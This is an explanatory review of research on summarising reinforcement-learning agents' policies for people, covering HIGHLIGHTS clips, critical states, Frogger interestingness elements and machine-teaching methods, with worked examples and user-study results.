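# Summarising the Strategies of AI Agents for the People Who Work with Them

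## Agents, policies and the tests a summary must pass

A policy summary is a compact description of how an artificial agent behaves across many situations. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model that books travel through a web browser. People who use or work beside agents often want to know in advance what they will do. Reading the code rarely helps, because in most modern agents a neural network picks the actions. Researchers therefore build summaries from video clips, graphs, rules, decision trees or plain text. Most of this work belongs to a field called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

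### A key, a door and fifty states

A small example helps explain the vocabulary. An agent is in a room of 25 squares, five by five, with a key on one square and a locked door in the wall. At each step, the agent can move one square in any of four directions, pick up the key, or open the door. A *state* is the agent's situation at one step. Here, it consists of which square the agent stands on and whether it holds the key, so there are 50 states.

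The designer also sets a *reward*, a number the agent receives after each action. Suppose the agent loses one point for each action and gains ten points for opening the door, which ends the run. *Reinforcement learning* means training an agent on rewards like these without telling it which action to take. Training produces a *policy*, the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Researchers write this rule as π(s) = a, though some policies instead give a probability for each action. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions from one run.

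The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy. An agent standing on the key's square, empty-handed and five moves from the door, needs seven actions to pick up the key, walk to the door and open it, so "pick up" is worth 10 − 7 = 3 points. If the agent wanders off one square first, it has to come back, so it needs nine actions and ends with 1 point. Suppose one square of the room is now lava, and an agent that steps on it loses 20 points and ends the run. For an agent beside the lava with seven actions still to go, the best action is worth 3 points and stepping into the lava is worth −20. The worst action is therefore 2 points worse than the best in the ordinary state and 23 points worse beside the lava.

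A new agent knows none of these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, it corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the agent rates "pick up" at 0 and its best action in the next state at 4, the reward is −1, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The reward plus the next state's value is 3, so the estimate moves halfway from 0 to 3, to 1.5. Q-values are therefore estimates from experience, and they can be poor for states the agent has rarely visited.

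### Why nobody can read the policy out

The policy for the small room could be printed as a table of 50 lines. Adding ten more yes-or-no facts to the state would lengthen the table to 51,200 lines. For an agent that drives a car, no table would be usable. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, point out that such an agent's state combines speed, weather, road conditions and the readings of cameras and radar, and that even an experienced driver has never met or thought about many of the combinations. The network's weights determine the action in every combination, but a person can't tell from a list of weights what that action is.

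People's ability to understand an agent is also limited. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne draw on older research into mental models, the pictures people carry of how a system works. These models are incomplete and unstable, and people are poor at using them to predict what the system will do. Agents and people may also represent the same situation differently, so even an accurate account of the agent's reasoning can be hard to follow.

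Much research instead explains single actions after they happen. For example, a clinician asks why the program prescribed a drug to a patient, and gets reasons. A summary is given beforehand and shows which treatment the program would choose for each of a range of medical conditions. Explanations of single actions are a poor substitute for a summary, because an agent may take thousands of actions to reach one goal and someone would have to read and connect hundreds of explanations. Saulières counts 176 works on whole policies and 90 on single actions. Only 29 of the 176 produce summaries in the narrow sense, while half of the 176 learn a policy in readable form, such as a decision tree, or fit a readable imitation to an opaque policy.

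### The proposal of 2018 and 2019

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne made summarising a named research problem in a short position paper, *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018), which they expanded a year later. They name three uses for summaries: choosing between agents that do the same job, such as voice assistants; working with an agent, as a surgeon does with a surgical robot; and deciding how much autonomy to grant an agent, or whether to approve its strategy at all. These uses call for different summaries. A buyer comparing two robots wants to see where they differ, while a surgeon needs to know the weaknesses of the robot in the operating room.

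Their framework splits the work into extracting informative states, representing those states, and building an interface.

Extraction has a formal statement. Given a simulator of the agent, choose a set of state-action pairs T = ⟨(s₁, a₁), …, (s_k, a_k)⟩, where k is the number of examples a person has time to look at. (Alternatively, find the smallest set that still guarantees, say, a certain coverage.) For video, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the matching definition: k trajectories, each a run of *l* consecutive states with their actions. The hard part is what to put in T. Amir and colleagues list several criteria:

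- how much hangs on the choice of action, which is the idea behind the clip method of Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*;
- coverage, so that a summary of a rescue robot doesn't consist of ten near-identical escapes from a collapsing wall;
- how likely the agent is to meet the state;
- disagreement, if the purpose is to compare agents.

They also suggest choosing examples from which a learner could reconstruct the policy. Another suggestion is to have people program their own agents for the task and see which situations their programs treat differently.

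Representation means translating the agent's inputs into something a person can understand. A search-and-rescue robot works from raw sensor readings, but its operator might need only the current map and the chance of a collapse in each area. Amir and colleagues expect this translation to require domain experts, and they call it a hard problem. The interface also has to fit the kind of agent: video suits a robot, while text or a chart may suit an investment adviser. Amir and colleagues also want users to be able to steer the summary, for instance by asking for the riskiest states or by describing a scenario and asking what the robot would do.

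Much of this was conjecture, and the 2019 paper describes itself as a position piece. It is also narrower than later practice. Amir and colleagues wanted to show how an agent behaves in scenarios, which they distinguished from conveying its underlying decision-making model, for example as a decision tree. But readers can also learn what to expect in many states from a small tree that imitates the agent, or from a page of prose like those a language model writes in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025).

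### Measuring fidelity

*Fidelity* is how well a summary matches what the agent does. Researchers measure it in several ways, depending on the form of the summary.

*Action agreement* is the share of states in which a summary gives the same action as the agent. It suits rules and trees, which give an action for every state. If a rule list matches the agent's action in 45 of the 50 states, agreement is 90%. That number means little without a baseline. If the agent moves right in 30 of the 50 states, the summary "it always moves right" already scores 60%.

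Clips cover only a handful of states, so the researcher needs a learning algorithm to rebuild a policy from them. In *imitation learning*, the algorithm learns a direct mapping from states to actions. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it first infers the rewards the agent was pursuing, then works out a policy from those. The researcher measures the *quality of the rebuilt policy* either by how often its actions match the original's in states outside the summary or by the reward it earns when run. These measures can give different results. If the agent reaches the door by going right and then up, and the rebuilt policy goes up and then right, the two choose different actions on most squares of the route but earn the same reward. A weakness of this approach is that the algorithm stands in for a human reader, and nobody knows in advance how people generalise from examples.

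Text summaries need a different test, because a sentence like "it avoids the left wall until it has the key" doesn't name an action for any particular square. One option is to compare the summary with a list of the agent's main behaviours, written by experts who have watched it. *Precision* is the share of the summary's statements that the experts' list supports. *Recall* is the share of the experts' list that the summary covers. Suppose the experts list five behaviours and the summary makes four statements, three of which each match a different behaviour on the list. Precision is 3/4, or 75%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%. Both figures are necessary because a summary can get high precision by making only one safe statement. Both are also only as reliable as the experts' list, which may leave out some behaviours.

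### Twenty states beside lava

All these scores are averages of some kind, and an average can hide errors in the states that matter most. In a larger room with 500 squares, there are 1,000 states, because the agent can be on each square with or without the key. The agent visits all of them. Ten of the squares are beside lava, which makes 20 of the states dangerous. Summary A gives the right action in the 980 ordinary states and the wrong one in all 20 dangerous states, so its action agreement is 980/1,000, or 98%. Summary B is right in all 20 dangerous states but wrong in 100 ordinary ones, so it scores 90%.

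The remedy is to weight the states. If each state *s* has a weight w(s), weighted fidelity is the total weight of the states the summary gets right, divided by the total weight of all states. One reasonable weight is the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-value in the state. If the gaps are the same as in the small room, 2 points in each ordinary state and 23 in each state beside the lava, Summary A scores (980 × 2) / (980 × 2 + 20 × 23) = 1,960/2,420, or 81%. Summary B scores 2,220/2,420, or 92%, which reverses the ranking. B scores higher whenever a lava state has more than five times the weight of an ordinary one.

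| How the states count | Summary A: wrong beside lava | Summary B: wrong in 100 ordinary states |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 98% | 90% |
| By the gap in Q-values | 81% | 92% |
| Lava states only | 0% | 100% |
| By time spent, with 1 step in 1,000 beside lava | 99.9% | 89.8% |

In the last row, weighting states by how often the agent is in them makes Summary A, the dangerous one, look better than before, because a competent agent spends little time near lava. Amir and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy separately for subsets such as important states or common states. Here, Summary A would score well on the common states and badly on the important ones. Weights from Q-values can also mislead, because Q-values are the agent's own estimates. An agent that has never fallen into the lava may assign similar values to stepping in and walking past. Its lava states would then weigh about the same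 as any others, and Summary A would again score near 98%.

### Measuring usefulness

The table of 51,200 lines has perfect fidelity, but it is too long for people to read. *Usefulness* is how much a summary improves what a person can do, so measuring it requires studies with people. These are expensive, and some researchers prefer to avoid them. *XRL-Bench* (2024) compares methods on fidelity and stability alone, partly on the ground that relying heavily on human judges rewards explanations for being persuasive. That concern is fair when the judges only give opinions, but much weaker when they have to give answers that can be checked.

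*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects tasks of that sort. The most common is the *prediction test*, in which the participant sees a state and the explanation, then picks the agent's next action from a list. For a summary, the state should be one the participant has not seen, because otherwise the test only measures memory. A single action is easy to score, but it can also be easy to guess, and a correct prediction may reveal little about whether the participant understands the agent's goal. The paper therefore also describes goal prediction, in which the researcher trains several agents in the same environment on different rewards, shows the participant an explanation of one of them, and asks which goal that agent is pursuing.

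*Identifying or ranking agents* is closer to a buyer's problem. Participants see summaries of two or more agents and say which will perform better, or match a summary to the right agent. A faithful summary can still fail this test because, as *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes, two agents of very different ability may act alike in the states their summaries happen to show.

*Joint performance* is the score that a person and an agent reach together on a shared task, sometimes along with the time they take. It is the measure closest to what a teammate cares about, but also the hardest to interpret, because a good team can do well without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation. Studies with people are scarce, and only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely in the field ran one.

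### Satisfaction ratings

Many studies also ask participants how clear, helpful or satisfying they found an explanation. A *satisfaction rating* records their opinion, not the explanation's fidelity or usefulness, and can be a very poor guide to performance.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred participants tried to identify an agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated how well they understood each kind of explanation, using a five-point scale.

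| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards to come | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the bare statement of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers based on it were barely better than chance. When they were very confident in those answers, they were right 20.8% of the time, though there were only 48 such answers. The reward forecast got the worst ratings but the second-best accuracy. This mismatch between felt understanding and performance should worry anyone who evaluates summaries by questionnaire. Each participant answered just four questions per explanation, and the explanations dealt with single moments of play, so the accuracy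 figures don't transfer to summaries of whole policies.

Experiments with empty explanations support the same conclusion. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which sound relevant but give no real help, and found no significant difference in how satisfied people were. The study also did not clearly show the expected differences in performance. Those differences are clearer in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), where the average error in the test phase was 2.52 with useful explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with empty ones. The group with empty explanations had also made the largest errors during practice, so the explanations may not be the only reason it did worst in the test.

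Ratings are still useful alongside an objective test because they bear on whether people will adopt a tool. Gyevnar and Towers also want researchers to check whether people's confidence rises and falls with their accuracy, since someone who is confidently wrong about an agent may be worse off than someone who had no explanation.

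## Video clips of the moments where the choice of action matters most

Watching an agent at work is the most direct way to learn its strategy, but most of what an agent does is uneventful. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, and someone reviewing the recording may give up before anything happens. Amir and Amir compare summarising an agent's behaviour to sports scouting, where agencies cut a player's games down to a highlight reel. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a similar reel for an agent. They wanted it to include failures as well as successes, although scouts' reels tend to show only successes.

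### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

The algorithm gives every state a score for *importance*:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

This score is the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-value in the state, which also served as a weight in the lava example. A driver who misses a turn in a city can take the next one and arrive at about the same time, so the gap is small. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the gap is large. Researchers had earlier used this score to decide when a trained agent should advise one that was still learning.

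Amir and Amir had each trained agent play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man 50 times. At every step, the algorithm computed the state's score, I(s), from the agent's Q-values. It kept a shortlist of five states. Once the list was full, a new state replaced the lowest-scoring one only if its own score was higher.

One frame of a game means little without the moves around it, so the algorithm saved a 40-step clip for each chosen state, made up of the state itself, the 29 steps before it and the 10 after. It then ignored the next 50 steps so that clips wouldn't overlap. If an even more important state comes up 20 steps later, the algorithm therefore misses it, and the clip has already ended. Because the algorithm chooses states while the games run, the computer never has to store whole games.

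If the most important moments all look alike, the reel will be repetitive. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state only with the most similar state on the shortlist. Suppose a shortlist of three has two clips of Pac-Man cornered by ghosts, with scores of 90 and 85, and one of Pac-Man reaching a power pellet, with a score of 40. The next candidate is another cornering, with a score of 80. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pellet clip with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it only with the more similar of the two cornerings, and since both score higher than 80, the shortlist stays the same. The variant needs a way to measure how different two states are, which is easy if each state is a list of numbers and harder if it is an image.

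### Best minus worst, or best minus second-best

The score depends heavily on which two Q-values go into it. Suppose the three actions in state A have Q-values of 60, 20 and 10, and the three in state B have Q-values of 90, 89 and 20.

| Scoring rule | State A: 60, 20, 10 | State B: 90, 89, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (HIGHLIGHTS) | 50 | 70 |
| Best minus second-best | 40 | 1 |
| Best minus average | 30 | 23.7 |

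HIGHLIGHTS ranks B first, although the agent there has two actions that are almost equally good. The other two rules rank A first. B could be a junction where two corridors are safe and a ghost is coming down the third, while A could be one where only one corridor is any good. B is more useful for judging whether the agent avoids disasters, because the worst mistake there does more harm, and A is more useful for judging whether it can find the one right move. Ranking by the difference in value between the best and second-best actions would leave B out of almost any reel, along with every other state in which the agent has two ways to avoid a catastrophe.

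Amir and Amir warn that their score may make little sense where an agent has many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst of them. Their own Pac-Man had at most four moves. The version of the game in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* has nine actions, including four diagonal moves that the game converts into ordinary ones. The agents often ignored these redundant actions, which always had low Q-values. Since a redundant action could be the worst one in any state, the gap between the best and worst Q-values would be a poor measure of danger. The study instead used the gap between the best and second-best for Pac-Man, and kept the original score for a driving simulator with five actions. Researchers therefore choose how to define importance for each environment, and people watching the clips should know which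 rule was used to select them.

### Choosing a Pac-Man player

To test whether the clips help people choose between agents, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, so in any pair, the one trained on more games was better. In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries of two agents side by side, with the game score hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents. Everyone chose using HIGHLIGHTS clips and two simpler kinds of summary, one made of clips from random points in the agent's games and the other of clips from the start of play, which imitates a user who watches until time runs out.

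The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If someone were right half the time with the other clips, HIGHLIGHTS would raise their accuracy to 92% in the first comparison and 70% in the second.

The larger figure is largely due to how weak the opening clips were. They were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, and Amir and Amir suspect this was because the best agent took more risks early on. Random clips are the fairer comparison. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only when people chose between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. People struggled to tell the two weakest agents apart with any summary, while even random clips made it easy to distinguish the weakest agent from the strongest.

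A second experiment, with 48 people, gave stronger results. Overall, the odds of a correct choice were about three times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and about five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high.

Many people explained their choice in that hardest pair by pointing out that the weaker agent got eaten in one of its clips, or that the stronger one ate ghosts. These are sensible reasons, but they rest on one or two events, and viewers could not know how often such events happened. In both experiments, some people also judged by how much of the maze the agent had already cleared, which depends partly on when in the game the clip begins. Amir and Amir recognise that people may give single events too much weight, and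 recommend that summaries convey how likely each situation is.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the first experiment, they chose better between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS again improved their choices without changing their confidence relative to random clips. Amir and Amir attribute this to viewers not knowing what a short reel has left out, so a bad reel can seem as complete as a good one. When asked which summaries were more helpful, participants preferred HIGHLIGHTS on average, but in the first experiment the preference was statistically significant only for the best agent.

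Picking the better of two players is a fairly coarse test, because it doesn't show that the viewer could predict a move or say what the agent is trying to achieve. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* came closer to testing this understanding by training agents with different priorities and asking people to work out what each one preferred. Among participants who saw only clips, those with HIGHLIGHTS clips did better in Pac-Man than those whose clips came from states sampled by frequency, but there was no significant difference in the driving simulator. The paper describes the contribution of HIGHLIGHTS as "fairly limited" and suggests that the driving agents had too few distinct behaviours for the choice of clips to matter. Even in Pac-Man, when an agent slightly preferred chasing ghosts to eating ordinary pellets, only 30% of people with HIGHLIGHTS clips recognised this,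 compared with 12% of those with frequency-based clips.

### Critical states and when to take the wheel

Unlike someone choosing a Pac-Man player, a passenger in a self-driving car has to decide when to take control. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia et al., 2018) proposes showing people the agent's critical states, in which it strongly prefers a few actions over all the others. If the car treats a red light as critical and stops, the passenger can relax at red lights, but should watch for jaywalkers if they never appear among the car's critical states.

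Huang and colleagues give two ways of finding these states. The first, which is the third rule in the table above, counts a state as critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average by more than a threshold. The second uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions, and counts a state as critical if its entropy falls below a threshold. An agent that always picks the same action in a state has zero entropy there. The entropy rule works without Q-values, but many trained agents behave almost deterministically everywhere, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with an algorithm that rewards acting as randomly as possible wherever the choice makes little difference. Even then, they found the Q-value rule more reliable in practice.

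Huang and colleagues first used the table-tennis video game Pong to test how people respond to flaws in a set of critical states. They built the sets by hand, instead of taking them from trained agents, so that they could control the flaws exactly. They divided 72 people into six groups. One group saw a correct set, and four groups each saw a set with a different flaw: a missing critical state, a harmless state wrongly included in a mild form, the same error in a serious form, or an agent that took the wrong action. The last group only read that the agent "wins in 95% of cases".

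Seeing a wrong action sharply reduced people's trust. Missing states and false alarms had no significant effect on trust, although people who saw them tended to take control somewhat more often. The result for missing states is worrying for any method based on clips, because a missing state may mean that the agent doesn't recognise a danger. Almost half of those who saw a correct set chose to take over in a critical state that the agent could handle. Each group had only about 12 people, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

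The main experiment used two neural networks that Huang and colleagues had trained to steer a car through highway traffic, one for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640, but the less trained one failed in some simple situations that the other handled. Huang and colleagues took the 10% most critical states from 10,000 steps of driving, sorted them into ten clusters and picked the most critical state from each. Each of the sixty participants saw these ten states, ten random ones or one minute of continuous driving.

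Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse driver than from the better one. They also rated the better driver higher, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Overall, they took control less often than people in the other two groups, even from the worse driver, which still failed in some of the test situations. The critical states therefore helped people tell the drivers apart, but also made them more willing to leave a flawed driver in control. Whether this is better overall depends on how harmful an unnecessary takeover is compared with a crash.

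### Common, rare and uncertain moments

Both methods so far select states where the choice of action has large consequences. An agent's weaknesses may lie elsewhere, for instance in a situation it has hardly ever met. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use several criteria, which they compute from counts and value estimates gathered while the agent trains and plays:

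- *Frequency*: the states the agent visits most and least often.
- *Certainty*: the states where it nearly always picks the same action, and those where its choices vary.
- *Minima and maxima*: states that the agent values no more, or no less, than any state that can follow.
- *Sequences*: the most likely route from a minimum to a maximum, such as from a tight spot to a goal.

To measure certainty, they divide the entropy of the agent's past choices by the highest possible entropy. With four actions, the result is 1 if the agent has chosen each equally often, 0.5 if it has split its choices evenly between two, and 0 if it has always chosen the same one.

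They tested the criteria on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps from log to log across a river to reach lily pads. They built three agents with known strengths and defects. The first was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from too far away. It was so cautious on the road that it often ran out of moves, and it reached only level 2. The third received a penalty of 10,000 points for falling into the river, twice the reward for reaching a lily pad, and so never left level 1. In 2,000 test games, it never fell into the river, but it was hit by a car 3,604 times.

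Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. They made eleven kinds of summary, most with four clips of about five seconds each, and showed each person six of them. Participants saw the three agents side by side, described only as "players", and said where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio then compared the answers with the agents' records.

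The table shows how far people's relative assessments of the three agents were from the truth. Zero is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible mismatch.

| Clips in the summary | Who can reach advanced levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Frequent states only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare states only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
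| Frequent and rare states | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of the six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence, minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Summaries showing only frequent states gave people the right idea about levels but the wrong one about who needed help, and those showing only rare states did the reverse. Combining the two worked for both questions. Adding variety alone didn't work, since the summary with one clip of each type was among the worst and left people least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio think the mixture confused viewers, and half of its clips showed rare or uncertain moments, which made the agents look worse than they were. A single sequence did surprisingly well for its length and left people most confident. Each summary received only 36 to 50 sets of answers, so small differences between rows mean little.

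No kind of summary gave people an accurate view of where the river-fearing agent needed practice. This is partly because Sequeira and Gervasio measured the need for practice in each part of the game by how often the agent died there, and an agent that refuses to enter the river can't die in it. A viewer who saw the frog hesitating on the bank and said it needed practice on the river would have counted as wrong, even though the agent couldn't cross the river. The study supports mixing common and rare states, but it doesn't show that the mixture beats HIGHLIGHTS, because none of the eleven kinds of summary selected clips by the gap in Q-values.

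### What the viewer doesn't see

Clips of extreme moments can badly misrepresent routine behaviour. The agent in the lava example spends one step in 1,000 beside lava, where the gap in Q-values is 23 points instead of 2. Once the agent had met lava often enough, HIGHLIGHTS would fill the whole reel with it. A viewer might conclude that the agent is reckless, or that the room is mostly lava. The Frogger results suggest that this risk is real, because people underestimated the best agent when they saw only its minima or its uncertain moments.

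The objection matters more for some jobs than for others. Someone deciding when to take over from a driver may need those rare moments and little else, while someone judging how the agent usually behaves needs typical ones as well. Labels could help with both jobs. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures for overall performance and a short description of what each clip is meant to show, and a caption such as "one step in 1,000" would take almost no effort to add.

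Errors in the Q-values are a more serious problem, because they make the method likely to fail on the agents that most need checking. For example, if an agent has never fallen into the lava, its reel may show no lava. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may miss states that people would call important, and suggest pooling the scores of several agents. They also say poor Q-values may be one reason people did not clearly prefer HIGHLIGHTS clips of the two less trained Pac-Man agents, though those agents also had fewer skills to show. The problem is worse because missing states did little to reduce people's trust in the Pong experiment. A reel chosen from the agent's own Q-values is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. To test safety, someone other than the agent should choose at least some of the situations.

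The score also needs a fixed list of actions to compare. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) says earlier summary methods share this limitation, since many robots choose from a continuous range of movements. Huang and colleagues dealt with it by dividing the steering range into 200 separate actions. With so many actions, a best-minus-worst score would compare the agent's choice with the worst available swerve, which is one reason to prefer their comparison with the average.

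Even a well-chosen reel leaves the viewer to work out the pattern. Huang and colleagues call this the main drawback of their approach, because the viewer has to know the task and guess which other states the agent would treat as critical. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), whose last author co-invented HIGHLIGHTS, raises the same problem. It points out that clips don't combine what the agent does into a general description, and proposes that a language model write one.

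The experiments with HIGHLIGHTS, critical states and Frogger date from 2018 to 2020 and used small games and simple simulators, so they are weak evidence of how well clips would work for today's far more capable agents. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, however. Admoni and colleagues compared their written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which they called a standard benchmark. Their conference version of May 2026 still described the clips used for comparison as state of the art, and reported that 75.5% of participants preferred the text. But the 2025 version found no significant difference between text and clips in how well people matched a summary to the right agent.

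## Examples chosen by a model of how people learn from them

Someone who has watched five clips of an agent still has to work out what it will do in situations the clips didn't show. HIGHLIGHTS and similar methods choose clips by properties of the agent, such as the gap in its Q-values, and leave that inference to the viewer. Other researchers assume a model of how people generalise from examples, then search for the examples that would let such a person reconstruct the policy most accurately. This is a form of *machine teaching*, which means choosing training examples for a learner when the teacher already knows how that learner learns.

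The choice of examples depends on how researchers assume people learn from them. They usually assume either inverse reinforcement learning, in which the viewer infers the agent's rewards, or imitation, in which the viewer expects the same action in similar states. Suppose two people see a taxi take the ring road at rush hour. The one who infers rewards concludes that the driver wants to save time, and so expects the shorter route through town on a quiet Sunday, while the imitator expects the ring road again.

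### Two goals and a slow lorry

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, applied this idea to a simulated self-driving car. Three of the four authors, including Huang, later worked on the critical-states paper. They wanted passengers to be able to anticipate how the car would drive in new traffic, for example whether it would speed up to merge in front of another car or brake to merge behind it. They assumed that the car maximises a weighted sum of features:

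R = θ · φ

Here φ is a list of features and θ is a list of their weights. The simulator had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. Huang and colleagues assumed that the passenger knows the features but not the weights. A passenger needs only a feel for the trade-offs and doesn't have to be able to write the weights down.

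The passenger starts with a prior belief P(θ) and updates it after each clip by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

Each ξ is the car's trajectory in one clip, and P(ξ | θ) is how likely the passenger thinks a car with weights θ is to drive that way.

Suppose the passenger considers only two goals, hurry and caution, with a probability of 0.5 each. The first clip shows the car on an empty road, driving in a way that has a probability of 0.9 under either goal. The new probability of hurry is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), which is still 0.5, so the passenger has learned nothing about the car's goal. In the next clip, the car comes up behind a slow lorry and overtakes it. A hurried car would do this with a probability of 0.8 and a cautious one with a probability of 0.1. The probability of hurry rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89. Another clip like this would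 raise it to 0.98.

A teacher with room for only one clip should therefore show the lorry. In general, the teacher looks for the traffic situations E₁ to Eₙ in which the car's driving would give the passenger the strongest belief in the true weights, θ*:

maximise P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) over E₁, …, Eₙ

Huang and colleagues' algorithm chose from 21,216 situations, each with three lanes and one other car. It added one clip at a time, always the one that raised this probability most, and stopped at ten clips or when no clip would raise it further.

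### Allowing for imprecise viewers

The lorry example assumed the values of P(ξ | θ). Earlier work on teaching machines had used *exact inference*, in which P(ξ | θ) is 1 if the trajectory is the best possible one under θ and 0 if it isn't. Such a learner needs very little teaching. In the driving simulator, the algorithm stopped after one clip because every other set of weights would have produced a trajectory that was at least slightly different in that situation, but people can't spot such small differences.

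Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the strict test with a distance, *d*, between the trajectory in the clip and the best trajectory under θ. They measured it in three ways:

- *by reward*: how much less reward the observed trajectory earns under θ than the best one;
- *by position*: how far apart the two trajectories are on the road, on average;
- *by strategy*: zero if both follow the same strategy, such as merging in front, and infinite otherwise.

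The models also differ in how the distance changes the viewer's belief. In the deterministic version, the viewer rules θ out if *d* is above a threshold τ. In the probabilistic version, P(ξ | θ) is proportional to e^(−λd), so a larger distance makes θ less likely but never rules it out. Suppose a cautious car's best trajectory would be 3 metres, on average, from the one in the clip. In the deterministic version, the viewer rules out caution if the threshold is 2 metres, but not if it is 4. In the probabilistic version with λ at 0.5, caution gets a likelihood of e^(−1.5), or 0.22, compared with 1 for a goal whose best trajectory matches the clip exactly. A viewer who began undecided between the two would then be 82% sure that the car wasn't cautious.

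Measuring distance by strategy gives the same result in both versions, which leaves five different models of an imprecise viewer to compare with exact inference.

### What passengers learned about the car

In the main study, 191 people each watched the clips chosen under one of the six models. Thirty failed an attention check, which left 161. They then took a prediction test with six new traffic situations. For each situation, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored their confidence rating and a wrong one scored minus that rating, so the test penalised confident mistakes most.

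Most of the models of an imprecise viewer did little better than exact inference. The best, which used distance by position with a threshold, did significantly better (p = 0.025), but Huang and colleagues picked it for this comparison because it had scored highest of the five, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The number of clips had almost no correlation with performance (0.03).

For a more demanding comparison, a follow-up had 28 people watch the car in eight randomly chosen situations. The best model's clips led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The single clip from exact inference seemed to be worse than the random ones.

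Huang and colleagues found a likely reason in people's errors. In each type of traffic, the car had two possible strategies, and people who had seen only one tended to think the car would always use it. An unbalanced set of clips can therefore make people's predictions worse. For example, people who had only seen the car merge in front were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had seen no merging at all.

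Huang and colleagues then changed the algorithm so that once further clips would barely raise the probability of the true weights, it added clips of any strategies still missing. In a test with 53 more people, half the clip sets came from the best model with this addition and half were random clips covering every strategy. Only the best model's clips with full coverage did significantly better than the original random clips (p = 0.049, compared with p = 0.159 for random clips with coverage). This evidence is borderline, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. They also concluded that people must do more with examples than infer rewards, and suggested that people may learn some of the policy directly.

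### Learners who go by similarity

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested this suggestion by making the learner an explicit part of the problem:

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) over summaries T of size k

Here M is the assumed way of learning, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that a learner of that kind would reconstruct from the summary T. The function ρ measures how similar the reconstructed policy is to the agent's real policy, π*. If M changes, the best summary may change.

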